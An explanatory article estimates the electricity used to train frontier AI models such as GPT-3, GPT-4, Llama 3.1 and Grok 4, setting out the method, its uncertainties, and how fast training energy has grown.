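# How much electricity it takes to train frontier AI models

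## What is counted in the energy of a training run?

Training sets the internal numbers of an AI model before anyone uses it. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI did in 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours. Both were frontier models, meaning models whose training used the most computation at the time of their release. Both figures cover the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders calculate nearly all of them, and the results depend on what they count.

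### What happens during training

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which start at random values. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software compares the prediction with the real text, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

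A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Recent frontier models take around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a primer from the research institute Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one of these operations each second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (or GPU), can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. In practice it does well under half that, because it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. At 35% of the maximum, one H100 would take about 9,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand H100s would take around 110 days and use about 80 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

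A developer can shorten a training run by adding chips, but chips are expensive and have to exchange results with one another throughout the run. A longer run needs fewer chips but delays the product. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that many training runs now exceed 100 days. In a separate analysis, it puts the economic limit at about nine months, because hardware and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

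### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data centre that draws 1 megawatt (MW) for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) uses 1,000 megawatt-hours, or 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh). One that draws 10 MW for 100 hours uses the same amount. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so 1 GWh would supply roughly 95 households for a year.

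News coverage of AI data centres usually gives their power in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Readers can't calculate the energy used to train a model from that figure without knowing how long the training run lasted.

### From the chip to the electricity meter

Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts, the maximum it was designed to draw. But the chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a typical server's power at 1,275 watts per H100. Epoch AI then adds 14%, its central estimate for computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. The total is about 1,450 watts, a little over twice the chip's rating. Estimators call the ratio of this total to the chip's rating the server overhead, and they commonly set it at about 2. The ratio varies by product, and Epoch AI's figures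 imply 1.74 for Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

The building also needs electricity for cooling, and it loses some in converting and distributing power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the facility's total power by the power its computing equipment uses. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run sites. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total electricity use by a quarter for the same computing work.

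With a PUE of 1.2, the H100 now accounts for about 1,740 watts at the facility's meter, of which the chip itself draws 40%. That agrees with Ostrovsky, who writes that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips. Ostrovsky also attributes a significant share of the remainder to cooling. On these numbers, though, the rest of the server and the network take 43% of the total, and cooling and electrical losses together only 17%. (Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so the true share for cooling is somewhat higher.)

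Companies do not always say which of these levels they mean. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this most likely refers to computing equipment alone, but allows a 10% chance that it refers to whole facilities. In that case, the computing equipment would draw about 1.1 to 1.7 GW.

The wattages so far are maximums. During a run, chips pause to exchange results, save progress or recover from a fault, and power use in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. Estimators correct for this with a load factor, which is the average power during the run as a share of peak power. They usually assume 75% to 84%. At 80%, a run that peaks at 100 MW and lasts 100 days uses 192 GWh, compared with 240 GWh if calculated from peak power alone. For the single H100, average draw at the meter falls to about 1.4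 kilowatts, so each GPU-hour uses about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, twice what the chip's 700-watt rating would suggest.

### What the figure leaves out

These multipliers do not include the energy used to make the chips. Published training figures normally omit it too, and report only the electricity the data centre uses during the run. Because a chip serves many jobs over several years, a training run's share of the manufacturing energy would depend on how much of the chip's working life it takes up. A 100-day run takes up about 5% of a five-year life, so it would account for about 5% of the manufacturing energy of the chips it used.

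The research before the final run is a much bigger omission. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, restart runs that go wrong and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the amount of this work at three companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had just disclosed their research spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For the third company, OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

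| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each released model to GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They matched spending to models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before release.

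These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval). At the top of that range, this model alone would account for 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, so "under a quarter" is a central estimate and the real share could be higher. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers only outside computing services, not the equipment it owns or leases.

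OpenAI is also the only one of the three at the frontier. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

These shares measure spending, so they only approximate shares of electricity. A rented chip costs the same when idle but draws less power, and chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run. Final runs therefore probably take a somewhat larger share of the energy than of the spending. Even so, if OpenAI's 2024 ratio is anywhere near typical of frontier developers, developing a new model takes several times as much electricity as its final run alone.

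### Where training ends and use begins

Figures for training energy exclude inference, which is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. The two used to be fairly easy to separate, but reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has made the distinction less clear. In this stage, the model generates many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating those attempts is the same kind of computation as answering a user.

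The electricity used for reinforcement learning still belongs to the final run, because it goes into making the released model, but it is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses chips less efficiently. They put ordinary training at 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed, and reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If ordinary training runs at 25% and reinforcement learning at 10%, the same number of operations takes two and a half times as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning. Energy estimates that apply one efficiency to the whole run don't account for this difference.

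Synthetic training data raises the same difficulty. A developer who runs a finished model to produce such data is performing inference, but Denain and Wu sensibly count this work as research. The IEA defines inference as the day-to-day use of deployed models, which excludes both cases.

### How AI's electricity divides between training and use

Published accounts of how AI's energy use is split between training and other work look hard to reconcile. *Scaling Intelligence*, an August 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, described AI's power demand as divided roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Eight months later the IEA wrote that the balance of AI's energy consumption had already "shifted decisively from training to inference", but gave no percentage.

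Some of the disagreement is about whether experiments count as training. If they do, the 2025 split is two thirds for developing models and one third for using them. If they are left out, training and inference have equal shares. Inference is not clearly ahead under either definition. However, use of models grew quickly between the two publications, and the IEA points to the spread of AI agents, which can use far more computation per request than a simple chatbot query.

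More recent evidence from individual companies does not show a decisive shift towards inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after a higher share went to R&D in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, or about 60% of its $6.8 billion cloud computing bill, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The newest figures, from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, put its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If the filing and the earlier reporting divide computing costs in the same way, Anthropic has been moving away from inference.

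The IEA could still be right, because it is describing AI as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to running smaller developers' models or recommending posts and advertisements. If the five used 45% of the total and put half of that into inference, while everyone else put 80% of their share into it, inference would take about two thirds of AI computing worldwide. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows that inference could take a large majority of AI computing globally even if it takes only half of OpenAI's.

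The company figures also measure spending or chip capacity, while the IEA discusses energy. To convert spending or capacity into energy, an analyst would need to know how heavily each use loads the chips.

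## How is a training run's energy estimated?

Outsiders can't read the electricity meter for a training run, so they multiply five numbers:

energy = GPU-hours × rated chip power × server overhead × PUE × load factor

Multiplying GPU-hours by each chip's rated power in kilowatts gives the kilowatt-hours the chips would use at full power. Server overhead and PUE scale this up to the whole facility, and the load factor scales it down from peak to average power. Measured server power can replace the rated chip power, server overhead and load factor.

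Some developers disclose their GPU-hours, or how many chips they used and for how long. Otherwise an estimator has to divide the training compute by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. This requires guessing the utilisation, which is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

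A chip's utilisation can be much lower than its load factor, because a chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic but still draws power. It can run at a fifth of its maximum speed while drawing most of its rated power.

### GPT-3: a calculation from measurements

OpenAI measured the speed and power of its chips while training GPT-3 and gave the results to researchers at Google, who published the energy calculation in 2021. The training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Each of OpenAI's Nvidia V100 chips performed 24.6 trillion operations a second, about 20% of its maximum, so the run took 3.546 million GPU-hours. Average power was 330 watts per chip, and the data centre had a PUE of 1.10:

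3.546 million GPU-hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

The calculation is often described as 10,000 chips running for 14.8 days. The 10,000 comes from an Nvidia press release, and the researchers used it to calculate the 14.8 days. The split between chips and days doesn't affect the result, since 1,000 chips running for 148 days would use the same energy.

The researchers list the 330 watts as a figure for the whole system, including memory, fans, the network interface and the server's ordinary processor. In their notes, they write only that OpenAI measured its V100s at 330 watts. But the V100 is rated at 300 watts and is unlikely to average more than that on its own, so the figure must include at least part of the server.

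Before these measurements came out, *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about software for tracking the carbon footprint of training, estimated that GPT-3's training run used 679 billion joules (189 MWh), about a seventh of the later figure. The estimate was low mostly because it assumed the chips ran at their maximum speed of 130 trillion operations a second. They actually ran at less than a fifth of that, so the run needed 5.3 times as many GPU-hours. *Carbontracker* also assumed each chip drew 250 watts and left out the rest of the server's power use.

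An earlier estimate for a different project was far too high. Google had run a neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one. In 2019, researchers outside the company estimated the search's emissions, assuming that Google had tested full-size models. Google had tested a smaller model and fed it an eighth as much data at each step. This misunderstanding alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre were also more efficient than the researchers had assumed, so their emissions estimate was 88 times too high overall. The search had used about 7.5 MWh. Some news coverage then presented the inflated figure as the emissions from training a single model.

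### GPT-4: a calculation from second-hand reports

In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy and AI* estimated that training GPT-4 used 42.4 GWh. The estimate starts from 25,000 chips with a combined rated power of about 10 MW. Multiplying by 2.03 for the rest of the servers and the network, and by 1.09 for cooling and other building loads, gives about 22 MW. The IEA then assumed that the run lasted around 14 weeks at a load factor of 84%. Exactly 14 weeks at 22 MW and that load factor would give 43.5 GWh, so the IEA's unrounded inputs must have been slightly lower.

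OpenAI never disclosed the chip count or the length of the run, although the IEA states the chip count as a fact. Both figures come from Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI says its compute estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reporting about the hardware and duration. It gives GPT-4 as an example of its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", which means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31 in either direction. Applying the same factor to the energy estimate would give a range of 1.4 to 1,300 GWh. The top of this range isn't credible, because 25,000 chips would have to run for more than eight years to use that much. Even so, the estimate is too uncertain for the decimal place in 42.4 GWh to be meaningful.

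The hardware assumptions have also changed since the IEA did its calculation. Epoch AI now uses a server overhead of 1.82 instead of 2.03, and its current table lists GPT-4 at 19 MW. Using 19 MW and a load factor of 75% would lower the IEA's estimate by about a fifth.

### Grok 4: a calculation from vague statements

For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. It used the chip's 700-watt rating, a server overhead of 2.03, a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 75%:

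246 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh. The number of GPU-hours is the least reliable part of the estimate, because Epoch AI based it on what it knew about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up for Grok 4. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague" and its own estimate as significantly uncertain.

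xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), but the site later doubled to 200,000 and the number online during Grok 4's training is unknown. Running 246 million GPU-hours would take about 102 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000. The energy would be the same, but peak power would be about 170 MW with 100,000 chips and 340 MW with 200,000.

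### A second figure of 310 GWh

The IEA's report also gives a figure of 310 GWh for the largest model in its dataset. This figure can't be independent confirmation of the Grok 4 estimate, because the IEA took its data from Epoch AI on 24 March 2025, more than three months before xAI released Grok 4.

The IEA does not name the model in its estimate, but gives it a peak draw of 154 MW. With the IEA's multipliers, that corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so the model is very likely Grok 3. If so, the IEA and Epoch AI estimates disagree even though their totals match, because Epoch AI got its 310 GWh for Grok 4 by scaling up from Grok 3, which should have used less. The two calculations use nearly the same energy per GPU-hour (1.30 and 1.28 kWh), so they must differ on how many GPU-hours Grok 3 took.

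Epoch AI now lists Grok 3's power draw at 110 MW, down from 154 MW. Its newer overhead figures alone would lower the estimate to about 137 MW, so it has probably also reduced the chip count, to around 80,000.

### The IEA's total for all large models

The IEA also estimated the electricity used to train all large AI models since 2020. It took the 283 models in Epoch AI's dataset with a training compute of at least 10²³ FLOP and handled them in three ways, depending on the data available:

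- Where the dataset had both peak power and training time, the IEA multiplied them together and applied the 84% load factor.
- Where it had only training compute, the IEA predicted the energy from a statistical relationship that it had fitted to the models with power data.
- Where it had neither, the IEA assigned the average of all the other models.

The total came to about 1,700 GWh, or roughly 0.1% of the electricity that the world's data centres used over the same years. The IEA presents it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right. The single 310 GWh model makes up 18% of the total, so an error in that one estimate would noticeably change the sum. Models with no data were assigned the average, which makes the total too low if secretive companies train larger models than open ones do, or too high if the missing data is mostly for minor models. The total also covers only models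 in the dataset, so it leaves out experiments and anything never released.

### How good are the hardware multipliers?

GPT-3's power was measured, so it can be used to test the method. Applying the Grok 4 multipliers to the V100's rated 300 watts gives 1.9 GWh for the same 3.546 million GPU-hours instead of 1.3 GWh, about 50% too high. Most of the error is in the power per chip. The multipliers imply an average of 457 watts for the chip and its share of the server, while OpenAI reported 330 watts.

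The Grok 4 multipliers would be even less accurate for Google's chips of that period. For the TPU v3, which had a rated power of 450 watts, they would give about 685 watts per chip. When Google trained four language models on TPU v3s in 2019 and 2020, the average draw per chip, including the rest of the server, was only 245 to 310 watts.

Those chips are old, though, and the multipliers were designed for the H100. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested that chip directly. It combined power readings from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 such servers. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts. The highest average in any training run was 7.79 kilowatts, 76% of the rating, for a language model with 13 billion parameters.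 A run on a model the size of GPT-3, spread over 64 servers, averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server. A stress test designed to load every processor fully reached only 8.4 kilowatts.

These readings fit Epoch AI's load factor of 75% better than the IEA's 84%. Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts a server's power from the amount of computation it is doing. On the workloads used to fit it, the model had an average error of about 11%, compared with 37% for simply multiplying the server's full power rating by the running time and 27% for using only the chips' rating. For large language models, the server rating is too high and the chip rating is too low.

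However, the largest cluster in the study had 512 chips, while frontier runs use tens of thousands. Bigger clusters need more network equipment, which raises power per chip, but their chips may also spend more time waiting for one another, which lowers it. One 64-server run averaged just 5.9 kilowatts per server, but it lasted only about two minutes, so start-up time may largely explain the low average.

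Server overhead and PUE are also uncertain, and Epoch AI has used several values for them. Its database formula multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the server and by 1.08 for the building in 2025, or 1.97 altogether. The Grok 4 estimate used 2.44, partly because 1.82 is the ratio for a single H100 server and leaves out the equipment that connects servers to one another. EPRI puts the requirement in a large cluster at around 1,500 watts per H100, or 2.14 times the chip's rating. For sites with Nvidia's newer GB200 system, Epoch AI also arrives at 2.44 but calculates it differently, multiplying 1.74 for the servers and other computing equipment by 1.4 for the building. The 1.4 is the PUE at maximum load, which is higher than the yearly average that companies usually publish.

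### Testing the method on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful test because Meta disclosed that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Meta didn't give the energy in megawatt-hours, but it reported emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. It calculated that figure from the chips' rated power and the data centre's PUE, without counting the rest of the server.

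The table below applies five methods to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4. The metered row uses an example from Newkirk and colleagues, who calculated that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 GWh, including cooling and electrical losses. The last row uses their figure of 68 GWh for the same cluster running at its full rated power. For the chips-only row, I assume a PUE of 1.1.

| Method | kWh per GPU-hour | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
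|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating and PUE only | 0.77 | 24 GWh | 189 GWh |
| Metered servers | 1.13 | 35 GWh | 279 GWh |
| Multipliers from the Grok 4 estimate | 1.28 | 39 GWh | 315 GWh |
| Multipliers from the GPT-4 estimate | 1.30 | 40 GWh | 320 GWh |
| Full server rating, no load factor | 1.57 | 49 GWh | 387 GWh |

The top and bottom rows use methods that the metering showed to be wrong. The middle three estimates are within about 15% of one another. Compared with the metered figure, Meta's method leaves out about a third of the electricity used to train Llama 3.1, and its emissions figure is too low by a similar proportion.

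### GPU-hours are the largest source of error

The energy estimate for a run on H100s is probably accurate to within about 25% if the GPU-hours are known, but few frontier runs have known GPU-hours.

Without reported GPU-hours, the accuracy of the estimate depends on what else the developer has disclosed. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who knew only that, and assumed a utilisation of 30% to 50%, would have estimated 21 to 36 million GPU-hours. That range includes the true figure, but it is already wider than the spread between the three reasonable rows of the table.

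If the training compute is also unknown, estimators have to rely on weaker evidence, such as benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate how much compute another model probably needed to reach its score. This works best for models built with similar methods, since a developer with better algorithms can get the same score with less compute. To turn the result into an energy estimate, estimators must also guess the utilisation before applying the hardware multipliers.

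Epoch AI's best confidence grade, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, and its middle grade allows for a factor of ten. The mistakes described earlier were of roughly this size. *Carbontracker* was off by a factor of 5.3 on GPT-3's GPU-hours, and the architecture search estimate was off by a factor of 18.7 on the amount of computation. For Grok 4, replacing the multipliers with metered values changes the energy estimate by about 11%, while halving or doubling Epoch AI's estimate of GPU-hours changes it to about 155 or 620 GWh.

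### What developers have to disclose

A developer could remove most of the uncertainty in these estimates by publishing the GPU-hours and average server power for each run. Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1. For GPT-3, OpenAI shared the speed and power of its chips, which let Google researchers calculate the GPU-hours. More recent disclosures are less useful. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power, according to Epoch AI, but those figures cover all of its work and can't be divided into individual training runs.

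The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. It can then make the same kind of calculation as outsiders, but with the actual GPU-hours. Companies must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national regulators on request, but the Act does not require them to publish it.

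## How fast has training energy grown, and why?

The power drawn by the largest training runs has slightly more than doubled each year, growing about 2.2 times. Their energy use has roughly tripled each year because the runs have also become longer. At these rates, over five years, power would grow about 50 times and energy use about 240 times.

The figures for power come from EPRI's white paper with Epoch AI. Among models in the top ten by training compute when they were released, training power grew by a factor of 2.1 a year over 15 years (90% interval 2.0 to 2.3). Counting only the top five from 2018 to 2025 gives a factor of 2.2 a year. The power capacity of the largest AI supercomputers grew slightly more slowly, by a factor of 1.95 a year.

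### From power to energy

A run's training compute equals its average power, multiplied by its length, multiplied by the operations its hardware performs per unit of energy. The growth rates multiply in the same way, so:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

In EPRI's example, compute grows 4 times a year, hardware becomes 40% more efficient and runs become 26% longer:

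4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27

To get energy growth, multiply by duration growth, which then cancels out:

energy growth = compute growth ÷ efficiency growth = 4 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.9

EPRI does not give this second rate, but it can be calculated from the same inputs. Combining the extremes of EPRI's ranges for compute and chip efficiency gives energy growth of 2.6 to 3.9 times a year.

### Checking the rate against GPT-3 and Grok 4

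The estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4 provide a rough check. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 62 months later. The Grok 4 compute figure comes from Epoch AI, and the growth rates are calculated from these two points.

| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 times | 4.2 times |
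| Energy (GWh) | 1.287 | 310 | 240 times | 2.9 times |
| Operations per kWh | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 times | 1.4 times |

All three rates are close to EPRI's, but the GPT-3 figure uses measured power, while the Grok 4 figure uses rated power with multipliers. Using the Grok 4 method for both models lowers energy growth to 2.7 times a year. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPU-hours for Grok 4 is too high or too low by a factor of two, the rate would be 2.5 or 3.3 times a year, respectively.

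The split of that growth between power and duration depends on chip counts that nobody has confirmed. If GPT-3 used 10,000 chips and Grok 4 used 100,000, average power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and duration by a factor of 1.45. If Grok 4 instead used 200,000 chips, power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year and duration by a factor of 1.27, which gives the same growth in energy.

If training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 42 GWh, as the IEA estimates, then training energy grew by a factor of 3.4 a year before that model and 2.4 a year after it. The estimate is too uncertain to show that growth slowed.

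### More compute, mostly from more chips

Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.2 per year since 2018 (90% interval: 3.6 to 4.9), compared with 6.7 per year before 2018. For language models alone, Epoch AI estimates growth by a factor of about 5 per year since 2020.

Developers keep increasing compute because models improve fairly predictably with more of it, a pattern known as scaling laws. They have done this mainly by buying more chips. Power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so nearly all the growth in power comes from using more chips.

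The price of electricity has done little to discourage larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At the electricity prices it assumed, 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's 310 GWh would cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. Most of the rest is the cost of hardware.

### More efficient chips

EPRI gives two estimates of how quickly chips have become more energy-efficient. Operations per watt rose 26% a year in a study of 47 chips used between 2010 and 2023, and 40% a year (with an interval of 30% to 60%) among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. The first estimate is statistically stronger because it draws on more chips, but the second is based on chips closer to those frontier developers buy.

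Efficiency gains in newer chips vary too much to show which rate is right. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, a gain of 27% a year over the two years between them. It draws 1,000 watts, compared with the H100's 700, but performs 127% more operations a second. Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out just over a year earlier.

These gains assume that chips run at full speed. The efficiency of real training runs also depends on utilisation and server overhead, and EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation. Better buildings could not save much more, because PUE cannot fall below 1. A facility with a PUE of 1.1 can cut its electricity use by at most 9% by lowering its PUE.

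### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips also save energy when they store each number less precisely. Most models that EPRI examined used 16 bits per number, but DeepSeek and Nvidia had trained models partly with 8. Halving the bits could in theory double efficiency. The real gain may be smaller, because lower precision can make training less effective and chips may spend more time waiting for data.

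Over the past ten years, according to Epoch AI, better hardware cut the power required relative to training compute by a factor of 12, lower precision by a factor of 8, and longer runs by a factor of 4. Only the first two save energy. Together they cut the energy used per unit of compute by a factor of 96, or about 1.58 a year. If compute grew 4 times a year, energy would then grow about 2.5 times a year. That is lower than the 2.9 from EPRI's example, which does not count changes in precision separately.

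Grok 4 may already have been trained partly with 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing its estimated compute by its estimated GPU-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit maximum. EPRI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 40%. Either xAI used lower precision for part of the run, its utilisation was unusually high, or at least one of the compute and GPU-hour estimates is wrong.

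### Longer runs

Training runs have lengthened by 26% a year since 2010 for notable models, and by around 50% a year since 2018 for frontier models. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days, Llama 3.1 405B took 90, and Grok 3 may have taken about 120. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

Training runs have become longer, and developers have used much of the extra time to do more computation rather than to use fewer chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

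Training runs can't keep getting 26% longer every year. At that rate, a 100-day run would grow to about 400 days after six years, well past the nine months that Epoch AI considers economic. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can either add chips faster, which will make power grow as quickly as energy, or accept slower growth in compute. EPRI warns that its formula cannot predict which they will choose.

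### Does efficiency lower the total?

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much energy a developer can save. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and it matched or beat Llama on benchmarks. EPRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 drew around 3 MW. Llama's training took 30.84 million GPU-hours over 90 days, which implies about 14,000 chips and, using the Grok 4 multipliers, a peak draw of roughly 24 MW. If energy fell in proportion to compute, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 4 GWh, compared with 35 to 40 GWh for Llama.

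DeepSeek's methods attracted wide attention in January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model. The next month xAI released Grok 3, which used about ten times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B and so about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3. All the large American cloud companies announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025.

EPRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. With chips also improving by about a third each year, the energy needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly fourfold a year. But frontier developers have kept raising performance, and Ostrovsky concluded in July 2026 that growth in model size had outweighed the savings.

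EPRI argues only that past efficiency gains did not stop compute from growing, and that cheaper training can make a larger run more worthwhile. That does not prove that efficiency caused the larger runs. Without the savings, developers might have scaled up anyway and used even more electricity, or they might have stopped scaling sooner.

A new model doesn't always need a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but thinks total development compute, including experiments, probably rose. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

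### Two forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Researchers were arguing about where these trends would lead before ChatGPT existed. In October 2021, Neil Thompson and colleagues published *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, which considered what it would take to cut the error rate on ImageNet, an image recognition test, from 11.5% to 5%. *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (Patterson, 2022) quotes their estimate that training such a model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

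No known training run has cost anywhere near that much. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 200 times lower. But Thompson and colleagues were estimating what one image-recognition result would cost, not predicting that anyone would pay for it. Language models have since led the growth in compute, so frontier spending is not a direct test of their estimate.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, objected that Thompson and colleagues had extrapolated from faulty figures, namely the 2019 estimate for Google's architecture search that was 88 times too high. They made a prediction of their own. If everyone in machine learning adopted four practices, total carbon emissions from training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade. The practices were:

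- using more efficient model designs
- using chips built for machine learning
- training in efficient cloud data centres
- choosing locations with clean electricity

Their evidence included GLaM, a Google language model from 2021 that activated only 8% of its parameters for each token. GLaM outperformed GPT-3 but took 456 MWh to train, compared with 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, and emitted 40 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, compared with 552. They also found that machine learning stayed at 10% to 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021, but Google's total energy use was growing.

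The prediction was about carbon, not energy, and runs to 2030, so it could still come true, but the evidence so far is against it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tonnes, about 280 times as much as GPT-3. xAI did not meet the clean-electricity condition because it relied largely on gas turbines. Epoch AI's figure for emissions per kilowatt-hour is 0.49 kilograms, higher than the 0.43 for GPT-3.

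Single runs have grown so much that Grok 4's final run alone would have used between a third and a half as much electricity as all of Google's machine learning training in 2020, including research. Google used 15.4 TWh that year. Machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of this, and about two fifths of that share, or 620 to 920 GWh, went to training. Nobody publishes worldwide emissions from training, but they seem very unlikely to have levelled off by 2026.

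Patterson and colleagues were right that efficiency would keep improving, and right to distrust the inflated estimates. But they also assumed that these savings would outpace demand for larger models, which has not happened so far.

### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have published an estimate of the energy or power used to train GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos or Gemini 4. Informal online guesses at the compute used to train some 2026 models rely on assumed chip counts and run lengths. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 5 has not come out yet.

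*Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) charts the record for training power in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026. The record is just over 100 MW, about 20 times the figure for GPT-3. It has not risen since early 2025, more likely because some newer models have no power estimate than because growth has stopped. Because of these missing estimates, recent claims that training power is still doubling every year are based mainly on models from 2025 and earlier.

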